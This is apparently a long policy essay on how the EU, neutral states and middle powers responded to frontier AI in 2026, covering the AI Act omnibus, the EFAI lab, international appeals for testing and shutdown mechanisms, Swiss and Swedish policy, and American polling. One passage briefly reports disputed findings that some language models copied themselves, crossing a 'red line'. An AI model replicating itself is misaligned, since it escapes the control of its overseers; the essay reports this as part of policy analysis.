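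The omnibus left the duties on the largest models in place, and enforcement began on schedule, so the law is about as strict for frontier AI as it was in 2024. The delays in the omnibus mostly helped the banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use AI, and the companies that sell it to them.

Critics see a broader retreat. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, regards the omnibus as a threat to hard-won protections. In June 2026 it joined a protest in Brussels against the influence of large technology companies. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, accuses the Commission of teaming up with industry to weaken the digital rules while praising guardrails in public (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*).

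The Commission is also cutting rules in areas other than AI. In August 2026 von der Leyen told French employers that she wanted to reduce companies' administrative burden by 25%, and that of small and medium-sized firms by 35%, by 2029. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference* (von der Leyen, 2026), she counted 12 omnibus packages that would save about €17 billion a year, of which six, worth €6 billion, had been agreed. Her reasons were expensive energy, fragmented markets and unfair competition, above all from China. This makes it harder to read the AI delays as a new judgement about the dangers of AI. Europe's leaders had become more worried about growth, and the AI Act was one of many laws that seemed to hinder it.

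### Paying to build

At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, before the omnibus, von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", huge data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission wants companies and researchers to use them to train the next generation of very large models. The same day, the Commission published a work programme that withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over damage caused by AI.

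Member states have to provide sites and some of the money, and Sweden is among those preparing to take part. In July 2026 its government gave the Swedish Tax Agency a task meant to make European gigafactories possible, partly to strengthen Sweden's independence (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige och EU tar första steg mot AI-gigafabriker*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which one researcher quoted by Soares and Jahangir describes as an attempt to triple the EU's computing capacity. Europe is trying to host more AI data centres while New York and Queensland put theirs on hold.

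Public money for European models was modest at first. OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million to build open models in European languages. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is much larger. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026 as a non-profit research lab. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a French presidency announcement, gives the starting sum as more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year over the same period.

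That is enough computing power for EFAI to train a model well above the AI Act's threshold. At 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100 during training, 100 million chip-hours would yield about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A model at the threshold would use around 7% of a year's allowance. EFAI might not use the computing power to train such models, because the Élysée emphasises long-term research beyond today's large language models. But seven governments and the Commission are creating a lab that could train models their own law presumes to be risky, and the Commission promises to speed up the approvals.

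EFAI was launched at a summit of the European Tech Creators Coalition, where government leaders and technology companies also signed a declaration. Regeringskansliet's *Deklaration om att stärka Europas ställning som en ledande kraft* (2026) gives the declaration's purpose as strengthening Europe's position as a leading force in technology and innovation. Sweden lists it among its international agreements. France published a similarly titled text the same evening, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (Élysée, 2026), with sections on the conditions for success and a joint call for action.

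Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens formed a standing group in June to ask the EU to cut rules faster, rethink its approach to mergers and build European champions, according to *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* (Stan, 2026). In December, the same seven companies and BMW pledged joint AI projects.

Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, will develop computing capacity for "cutting-edge AI models". The French presidency, which has an incentive to be optimistic, expects the eight companies' projects to add up to €150 billion a year to the EU's economy by 2030–2035. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total.

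These companies depend heavily on exports and favour building AI as long as it helps their trade, as Solingen's theory would predict. European identity has not changed their position.

A week before the summit, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the EU would also launch a €50 billion fund for strategic technologies such as AI (Blick's *L'UE veut un fonds souverain de 50 milliards pour l'IA* (2026)). Only part of that will go to AI, and still less to frontier models. But the sum is large for a Commission that was best known in technology for its rules.

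### Has the identity survived?

Europe arguably still sees itself as a regulator and is now applying that identity to its own industry. The *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which European governments adopted the day before the Commission proposed the omnibus, counts "setting and enforcing our own legal framework" as part of digital sovereignty. Greens/EFA, a European Parliament group that is friendlier to regulation, likewise defines sovereignty in its *European Technology Sovereignty Declaration for open, competitive and resilient digital infrastructure* as the capacity both to build digital systems and to regulate them effectively. On this view, Europe needs its own AI partly to make its rules effective. EFAI's commitment to open science and non-profit status would be an example of values shaping how Europe builds AI.

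The EU also kept its obligations on frontier AI developers despite American pressure. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Most of the developers covered by these rules are American, so the Commission could have offered to drop the obligations to avoid tariffs. Instead, its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 as planned.

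In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen went further, calling on Europe to "pace the frontier" and saying she would invite the leading American labs to discuss the risks. Five days later she joined the leaders of 20 countries in calling for mandatory testing. She also told Parliament that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir note that a year earlier she had described European AI as essential to Europe's future independence.

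She does not seem to have meant the new line as a policy of doing without the most advanced models, which would have been remarkable for a large economy with engineers and money. In the same speech she pointed with pride to the gigafactories. Eleven weeks later, at the Tech Creators summit, she argued for investing where Europe's dependence was most dangerous, because the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies. Macron told the same audience that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate, and that "we want to win this race". Another EU official had just said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)).

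These statements support a harsher interpretation, that Europe was happy to be a regulator as long as the rules cost it little. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT did not exist and hardly any European company was building large general-purpose models. France and Germany began to resist as soon as they had developers to protect. The rest of the retreat followed a similar pattern, with the Commission postponing the high-risk rules, which impose costs on companies all over Europe, but keeping the frontier rules, whose costs fall mostly on a few companies in California.

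That pattern has a plausible innocent explanation. The technical standards that companies needed in order to follow the high-risk rules were late, so postponing those rules made practical sense, while frontier models were becoming more dangerous. The Commission would have had good reason to treat the two differently even if every frontier developer had been European, so its choice of which rules to keep and which to postpone can't settle the question.

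France, Germany and Italy called for lighter rules in their joint paper of November 2023, when their developers were small and the threat from outside was much weaker. The paper came before Trump's second term, the restrictions on technology that von der Leyen complains of and the missed deadlines for standards. This timing suggests that the three governments did not share the regulator identity very deeply to begin with. That identity was strongest in the Parliament and the Commission, and the Commission was still publicly defending the timetable in July 2025. The Commission reversed its position that autumn after months of pressure from European companies and governments, as well as from Washington, with no new evidence that high-risk AI had become safer.

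The change in how leaders talk about Europe supports the same conclusion. *State of the Union 2025* (von der Leyen, 2025) said that Europeans were uncomfortable with the language of fighting because their Union was fundamentally a peace project, and then called for a fight for Europe's independence. Manners had based his theory on the idea of the Union as a peace project. By December 2026 independence had become the main reason for building AI, much as Swiss ministers in 1958 had used neutrality as a reason to want nuclear weapons. Regulation remains part of Europe's self-image, but independence is now part of it too, and that favours building AI.

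Europe has therefore kept its rules for frontier AI but has not restrained its own frontier AI. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still has no clear red lines and no answer to what it would do about a system that nobody can show to be under human control. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface adds that a regulator needs people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and that such expertise tends to accumulate where the models are built. A publicly funded lab could help the Commission regulate as well as help Europe compete.

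The governments behind EFAI will soon have to decide what the lab may do with its computing power. They could require outside evaluations during training, or agree on capabilities the lab will not pursue, even where the AI Act imposes no such duty on research. Either condition would be a real limit, because the lab will have the means to proceed without it. If a model from EFAI or Mistral fails an evaluation, the Commission will have to choose between withdrawing a European champion's product and treating it more leniently than it would treat an American one.

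## What have neutral states and middle powers done about frontier AI?

Middle powers called for tighter control of frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. Governments outside the United States and China signed two international texts, on 21 September and 9 November, and Britain proposed a third on 30 November. All three mainly address what AI companies should do. None commits a government to train, host or use less AI than it otherwise would, and several signatories are paying to build more. Sweden and Switzerland, which both debated building nuclear weapons and decided against it, were not among the first signatories of either signed text.

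### What the texts ask for

| Text | Governments | Requests to companies | Tasks for governments | Any limit on the signatories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluation | Common standards, shared incident reports, exploring an international institution | No |
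| Paris Declaration | Nine countries | Disclosure of known risks, and the means to shut a model down | A common evaluation framework, clearer liability, whistleblower channels | No, though developers must be able to halt training |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Britain, for the G20 | Disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | Human oversight and beneficial use of AI | None so far |

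The Call came from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, after weeks of warnings from scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies. By late October it had signatories from 29 countries (Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*). A day after the launch, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), and neither had Russia. The Call therefore began without any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

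Two days after the launch, the Security Council met to discuss AI. The Council can order every UN member to act, but any permanent member can veto this. Støre and Stubb chose an approach that avoids the veto. The institution they want UN members to explore could also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Willing countries could found such a body by treaty, though it would have little to inspect if the United States and China stayed out.

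There is no agreement on where those thresholds lie. Bello, writing before a Canada-EU summit in Montreal, argues that states can't act together on a threshold they haven't defined and may not know a company has crossed. Companies currently set their own thresholds and can change them. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its new model met the literal wording of its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but said the model did not reach the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. Testers also disagree about whether models have crossed a given threshold. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves, but Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had.

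The most capable models are often ones that companies use only in-house, so Bello urged Canada and the EU to use the Montreal summit to jointly demand visibility into them. The demand would fall on American companies, and Canada and the EU would lose little except American goodwill.

Washington has also been pressing its partners to call the technology "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September defines the term to cover everything that "artificial intelligence" covers. Bello points out that the term then no longer marks a level of capability at which stricter checks could begin. In October the chair's statement from the International Monetary Fund's steering committee used "advanced intelligence technologies" instead of "artificial intelligence". Partners that give way on vocabulary may find it hard to resist on issues where more is at stake.

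France hosted the next round. The Prime Minister of Canada's version of the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The version that Government.nl published the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and includes verification among the matters on which the signatories want immediate results. Only five of the 20 countries that launched the Call appear. Germany is missing, although the German developer Black Forest Labs signed. Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese company are also missing.

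The Paris text asks for less outside scrutiny than the Call. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Instead of creating a new institution, the signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. This is probably partly because Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral had to be willing to sign.

The Paris text is stronger than the EU's AI Act on what happens before a model's release, because the promised shutdown mechanisms also apply to training and internal use, which the Act barely covers. But developers don't promise to stop at any particular level of danger.

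France could have made a concession on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The French company Mistral publishes many of its models this way, and users can remove the safeguards. The developers who signed in Paris "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models for research, but they do not agree to withhold any model.

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). This criticism seems right about the governments, which promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so a country with weak standards has little to enforce.

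Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the countries that build nearly all frontier models. Britain is also one of the few middle powers that could limit frontier research at home, because Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September.

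### Do the signatories share an identity?

National identity fits fairly well as an explanation for some of the Call's signatories. Norway hosted the secret talks that led to the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians in 1993. Canada helped to create UN peacekeeping in 1956 and hosted the signing of the treaty against landmines in 1997. Both countries have long presented themselves as bridge-builders. South Africa destroyed its own nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil, though in return for assistance. These events long predate the Call, so using them to explain why the countries signed it is not circular.

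The list as a whole fits much less well. Eleven of the 20 original countries belong to NATO, an alliance that relies on nuclear weapons, and three of those (Germany, the Netherlands and Türkiye) probably have American ones on their soil. Among countries that call themselves neutral, Ireland and Moldova signed, but Austria and Switzerland did not sign at the launch. Of the eight possible nuclear states in the secret study that Kennedy received in 1963, four never built a bomb. Two of those, Australia and Germany, signed at the launch, and the other two, Japan and Sweden, did not.

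The United Arab Emirates is the hardest case to explain by national identity. It appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, and a state research institute develops the Falcon models. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, a hundred times the threshold for New York's freeze. The Emirates presents itself as a country that builds AI, yet it found the Call acceptable and signed it.

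The leaders' statements are better evidence than the list of signatories. In the Finnish announcement of the Call, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026), Stubb describes a choice between competing, cooperating and withdrawing, and calls cooperation the right one. In the Norwegian version, quoted in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), the third option is to slow development down. In both versions, one of the two leaders behind the Call mentions holding back as an option but prefers another.

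Støre came a little closer to asking for restraint. He said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. But he also praised AI for strengthening the economy, speeding up scientific breakthroughs and making companies more competitive. Neither leader's statement mentions Norway's record as a mediator or Finland's long history between East and West. The Call appeals to international law and the need for all countries to share in AI's benefits.

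Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, gave a plainer reason on the radio that day. When the interviewer asked what an appeal would change, he accepted that the question was fair but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means available, because only a few companies in a few countries are at the research frontier.

Micaelsen's reason would apply to almost any country without a leading AI company, whatever its national identity. It explains how Norway and the Emirates could sign the same document, and why they addressed their demands to mostly American companies. It also fits the absence of the United States and China, which would have had to impose the rules on their own firms. Britain and France, which also have important AI laboratories, were not on the first list of signatories either, although both signed the vaguer Paris text seven weeks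 later.

Identity may still help to explain who took the lead. Norway has diplomats with long experience of this sort of initiative, and the Emirates could have written an appeal but did not. Governments may also have followed countries they feel close to, which Rublee calls identification. Eight Nordic and Baltic countries coordinate much of their foreign policy, and all but Lithuania and Sweden were on the first list. Regional habit could therefore account for some signatures, but signing an appeal because the neighbours did is a much smaller commitment than giving up a data centre.

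### Building at the same time

In March 2026, six months before the Call, Canada and Norway published the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*. It begins with shared values, including democracy, human rights and the rights of Indigenous peoples, but most of the rest is about building technology. The two ministers agreed to explore widening access to computing power, reducing bureaucratic burdens on companies and bringing Norway into the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which aims to make its members less dependent on foreign technology. They also agreed to explore working together on frontier models that have safety "as a foundational design principle".

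That phrase comes closer than anything else in the statement to a bridge-builder's view of AI, and it describes how Canada and Norway might build a frontier model. A country that sees itself as responsible can easily conclude that it should have its own responsible model.

Norway signed another statement on 12 November, three days after the Paris meeting. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two countries agree to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure and new AI hardware. Their defence AI units are to look for chances to develop, test and adopt military AI together. The statement also covers Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway exchanging methods for testing advanced models. It creates no legal obligation on either country to build AI or to restrain it.

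Norway has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. The group is part of a US strategy to stay ahead of China. Membership makes sense for a NATO country with minerals and hydropower, but it could make China less willing to treat Norway as an impartial mediator.

Finland went furthest in combining the two policies. Ten weeks after Stubb launched the Call, Finland helped found EFAI, the publicly funded European laboratory with enough computing power to train models above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Germany and the Netherlands, which had also signed the Call, were founders too.

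The signatories can't claim to be holding back from building AI, but that doesn't make them hypocrites. In the Call, they asked for testing and oversight, which a government can want for its own laboratory as well as for OpenAI. There is also a respectable argument for building, since countries with no computing power or expertise can't check what the leading companies tell them.

Sweden followed a similar double-track policy in the early 1960s, when it promoted disarmament while keeping the ability to make a nuclear bomb. But Sweden had postponed the decision to build one, whereas most of today's middle powers are adding computing power as fast as their budgets and electricity grids allow while their diplomats ask for rules.

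Neutral states and middle powers could refuse to host very large AI training runs if they wanted to. In June 2025 the Norwegian government announced plans to temporarily ban new data centres that mine cryptocurrency by the most power-hungry methods, because it wanted to keep the electricity for uses it considered more valuable. A rule against hosting very large training runs would need much the same powers, so Norway could make one but lacks a reason to.

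### Sweden buys chips and prepares its defences

All the other Nordic countries signed the Call on the first day. Norway, a founding member of NATO, and Finland, which joined the alliance a year before Sweden, took the lead in 2026. Sweden had proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1957, and Alva Myrdal spent years pressing the great powers to disarm. If the identity Sweden acquired in the 1960s still guided its policy on dangerous technology, one would expect it to have helped write the Call.

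Timing may be part of the explanation. The Call came out eight days after a Swedish election that left it unclear who would form the next government, and a prime minister in that position has more urgent work than signing appeals. But the election doesn't explain the decisions Ulf Kristersson's government made before and after it, nearly all of which aimed to protect Sweden from AI or get more of it.

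On 9 July Sweden's government told the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, to coordinate and strengthen cybersecurity in response to new AI models, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen agerar för att stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026). Three weeks later the government took its first step towards European AI gigafactories. It took the next step on 22 October, when it authorised the Swedish Tax Agency to enter a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC, the EU body that buys supercomputers, according to Regeringskansliet's *Nästa steg i satsningen på europeiska AI-gigafabriker* (2026).

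On 2 December, Kristersson signed the declaration in Paris on making Europe a leading force in technology. Ericsson's chief executive also signed, and Sweden will host the next meeting, as Hannasdotter (2026) reports in *Kristersson och Ericssons vd skrev under AI-upprop i Paris*. The international text on AI that Sweden chose to sign that autumn was therefore about competing.

The cybersecurity assignment resembles the "protection programme" of 1958, but protection was then the alternative to building nuclear weapons. Today the government does not have to choose between strengthening Sweden's defences and helping to buy chips, and can do both in the same month.

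Sweden also has no plan for its own frontier model that opponents could ask the government to cancel. The 1950s proposal for a Swedish atomic bomb had a design, an annual cost and a general demanding it. The AI gigafactories are the closest equivalent today. A Swedish party worried about frontier AI could ask that the country's share of the computers be used for work other than training very large models. The limit would be modest but real, because Sweden is paying for the computers.

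A few Swedes are asking for more. Olle Häggström, the critic who found Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short, is a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg. Before the election, he asked the parties about a pause. Pause AI Sweden, the local branch of an international campaign, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Both are trying to persuade politicians from outside, whereas Inga Thorsson sat on the governing party's board.

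A Swedish pause campaign would be much harder to ignore if it won over people in positions like hers. Kristersson's coalition now includes the Centre Party, which he needs to govern, so a faction there that objected to the gigafactories could cause him serious trouble. Campaigners could also approach the unions, whose members have reason to worry about AI's effect on their jobs. This would broaden the campaign beyond people who fear losing control of AI, though its supporters might want quite different limits.

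### Switzerland prepares to be the host

Switzerland's main contribution will be the next world summit on AI, which Geneva is due to host on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the environment minister, has represented the government on AI. He said that AI governance should put people at the centre (Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026)). Two days later, he said that international rules are a good thing if they are "minimal" (Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026)).

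Switzerland's domestic rules will probably be light as well. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to change Swiss law mostly sector by sector. Neither step would restrict how capable a model may be. Thirty members of parliament have formed a group on AI before the public consultation on the Swiss rules, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

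Parliament wants more from the summit than Federal Councillor Rösti does. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reports that members of every parliamentary group in the lower house want the summit to focus on AI's global risks. The Federal Council supports a cross-party motion that calls for an ambitious summit and money to fund it, but opposes a motion from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues. Their motion would have Switzerland use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from especially powerful AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government partly shares the motion's concern.

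Switzerland did much the same with the nuclear ban treaty. It helped start the diplomacy, then declined to join. A summit lets the Federal Council take the traditional Swiss role of host and mediator without binding itself. If the Geneva meeting did start a treaty process, the government could still decline to join the treaty.

National identity features in the Swiss debate. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, writes that Switzerland has a trustworthiness and a long tradition of precision that both the United States and China lack. He wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks. He suggests that Geneva could host negotiations on rules for dangerous AI, as Basel has for large banks, and that a Swiss institute could test models independently.

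But Andrey draws on the same tradition to argue for building AI. He proposes a decentralised "AI CERN", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, to which Switzerland would contribute a language model and a supercomputer. Switzerland would become the place where people develop trustworthy AI as well as negotiate about it. Both Andrey and the Federal Council in 1958 used an idea of what makes Switzerland special as a reason to have a technology, though Andrey's aims are far more peaceful.

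CERN could also provide a model for restraint. Its founding convention forbids work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results. An AI laboratory that adopted a rule against military work would give up a use of its models that governments clearly want, as the British-Norwegian statement shows. A duty to publish is more awkward as a form of restraint, because openly releasing a powerful model would make it available to everyone. Andrey's article proposes neither rule.

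Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the Swiss model, Apertus, in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each token, puts the training at about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly two thirds of the level at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

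Apertus therefore isn't a frontier model, but Switzerland could train something larger. Alps, the supercomputer in Ticino, has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the machine could reach the EU's threshold in about a month and ten times that amount in about nine months. Climate researchers and other scientists also need Alps, so nobody is likely to reserve it for that long. Still, a Swiss decision not to train above a certain size would count as restraint, because Alps makes such training possible.

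The Swiss parliament is keener than the government to spend on AI. By March 2026 both chambers had backed a motion for a sovereign Swiss AI infrastructure, against the Federal Council's wishes. A lower-house committee had approved it by only a tiny majority (Netzwoche, *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur*, 2026). So far, no scandal like the Mirage affair has made parliament more careful about AI spending.

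Swiss campaigners, unlike Swedish ones, could force a national vote on, say, a ban on very large training runs in their country by collecting 100,000 valid signatures. The votes of 1962 and 1963 show how this could backfire. A defeat would let the government claim public support for building frontier AI, and voters might well reject a ban on something that no Swiss company or university was about to do.

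### The offer that Sweden once made

When Sweden offered in 1962 to join a nuclear-free zone if the nuclear powers stopped testing, it was offering to give up its own option to build nuclear weapons, so other governments had reason to take it seriously. None of the three texts of 2026 contains an offer like that. Canada, Norway and the Emirates have electricity and land that AI companies want. They could promise to host no training run above a stated size unless outside evaluators have access to the model, or to stop expanding their own frontier projects if the United States and China agree to a slower pace. The first promise would cost them investment, perhaps a great deal for Abu Dhabi. The second would require nothing of them until the United States and China agreed, but it would at least commit them to following.

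Governments have understandable reasons to avoid both. A developer could take its data centre to a neighbouring country, and a middle power that waited might become even more dependent on American models. Sweden could tolerate similar worries for a decade because a bomb would have taken about that long to build anyway, and because part of the governing party wanted to wait. Støre and Stubb have not had to satisfy such a faction, and they are appealing to companies that release new models every few months.

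## Does public support for AI limits reach government decisions?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, yet no federal law limits how capable an AI system may become. Public opinion has had more effect on data centres, which voters can fight through local councils, state governments and ballot measures. The United States is the hardest test of the idea that public worry leads to restraint. American companies build most frontier models, so the country would lose more from a limit than almost any other, and President Trump opposes slowing down.

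### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

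This majority predates the warnings that company heads gave in September, so those warnings don't seem to have created it. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, which may be why only 19% chose "about the right pace", compared with 27% in the AP-NORC poll. In early May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters said the same. These pollsters used different questions and samples, so the figures can't show a trend.

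CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Democrats and Republicans may be starting to diverge on AI. When YouGov asked at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so. The change of pollster could explain some of that difference, but Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a similar shift on a different question. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, and by August 2026 the figures had almost exactly swapped. Republicans may be following Trump, much as Swedish voters may have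 followed their leaders' talk of disarmament. Even so, 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation of AI, close to the 62% of Democrats who did.

### The same voters, for and against a ban

Americans' support for a ban depends heavily on which alternatives the pollster offers. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, and published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The poll had a margin of error of 4.2 points.

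| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| A local data centre with no AI-specific rules or a ban on it | 57% for the ban |
| A local data centre with safeguards or a ban on it | 47% to 38% for the data centre |

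Voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 46 points, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 45. A campaigner and a lobbyist could each accurately quote one of those results. The voters were fairly consistent, choosing mandatory standards when offered and a ban mainly when the only alternative was no regulation.

The institute also asked people whether they agreed with certain statements, and 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. If nobody can show that, the statement amounts to a ban, yet it got about four times the support of the option that used the word "ban". Part of the gap probably comes from the format, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. The rest may come from the condition, because "not until it is safe" sounds like a standard even when it would stop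 the same project.

The AI Policy Institute is not a neutral pollster. Its *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for AI oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. This is a reason for caution about the headline figure of 78%, but it makes the weak result for a ban more believable, since an organisation with those aims had little reason to want a weak result.

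Answers change again when the question mentions China. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or setting strict rules that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict rules for 33%, and 23% were not sure. In an older poll, the conservative America's New Majority Project asked the same people twice about developing AI as quickly as possible. Support rose by 14 points, to 33%, after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. Competition with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down, persuades some people, but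 not a majority in any of these polls.

Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill most often quote a poll finding that 68% of likely voters back it. On 10 September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported the survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation. The sponsors had announced the bill a week earlier but did not unveil it until 23 September, so respondents were judging a description. The bill also combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause and a new regulator, and someone could support the package mainly for the regulator. The poll shows that the bill can attract a majority when people hear about it by itself, but the AI Policy Institute's results suggest that much of that majority would switch to mandatory standards if the bill's opponents proposed them instead.

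### Worry in other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most of the other countries Pew surveyed in spring 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. Across all 25 countries, the median shares were 34% of adults more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

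Worrying about AI is not the same as supporting regulation, however. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 70% thought AI needed regulation. Both surveys predate the developments of 2026, and neither asked about limits on model capabilities.

Figures for China need more caution. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. People there may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, and the question was about products rather than frontier models. The survey suggests that the Chinese public is not pressing its government to slow down, but it does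 not show that the public would object if the government did.

Public worry alone does not seem to be enough to produce limits on AI. If it were, the United States would probably be among the first countries to have them and South Korea among the last. Public opinion also poorly explains which governments signed the international appeals of 2026, since many of them have publics that are less worried about AI than Americans are.

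### How often majorities get their way

For decades, political scientists have studied whether public opinion affects policy, mostly in the United States. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion had changed noticeably. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion in about two thirds of cases. Policy matched opinion more often when the change in opinion was large and people cared about the issue.

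*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and whether the US government adopted each one within about four years. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Once the study accounted for the views of affluent Americans and organised interests, average citizens had almost no separate influence. Critics answered that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals, and that when they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more often.

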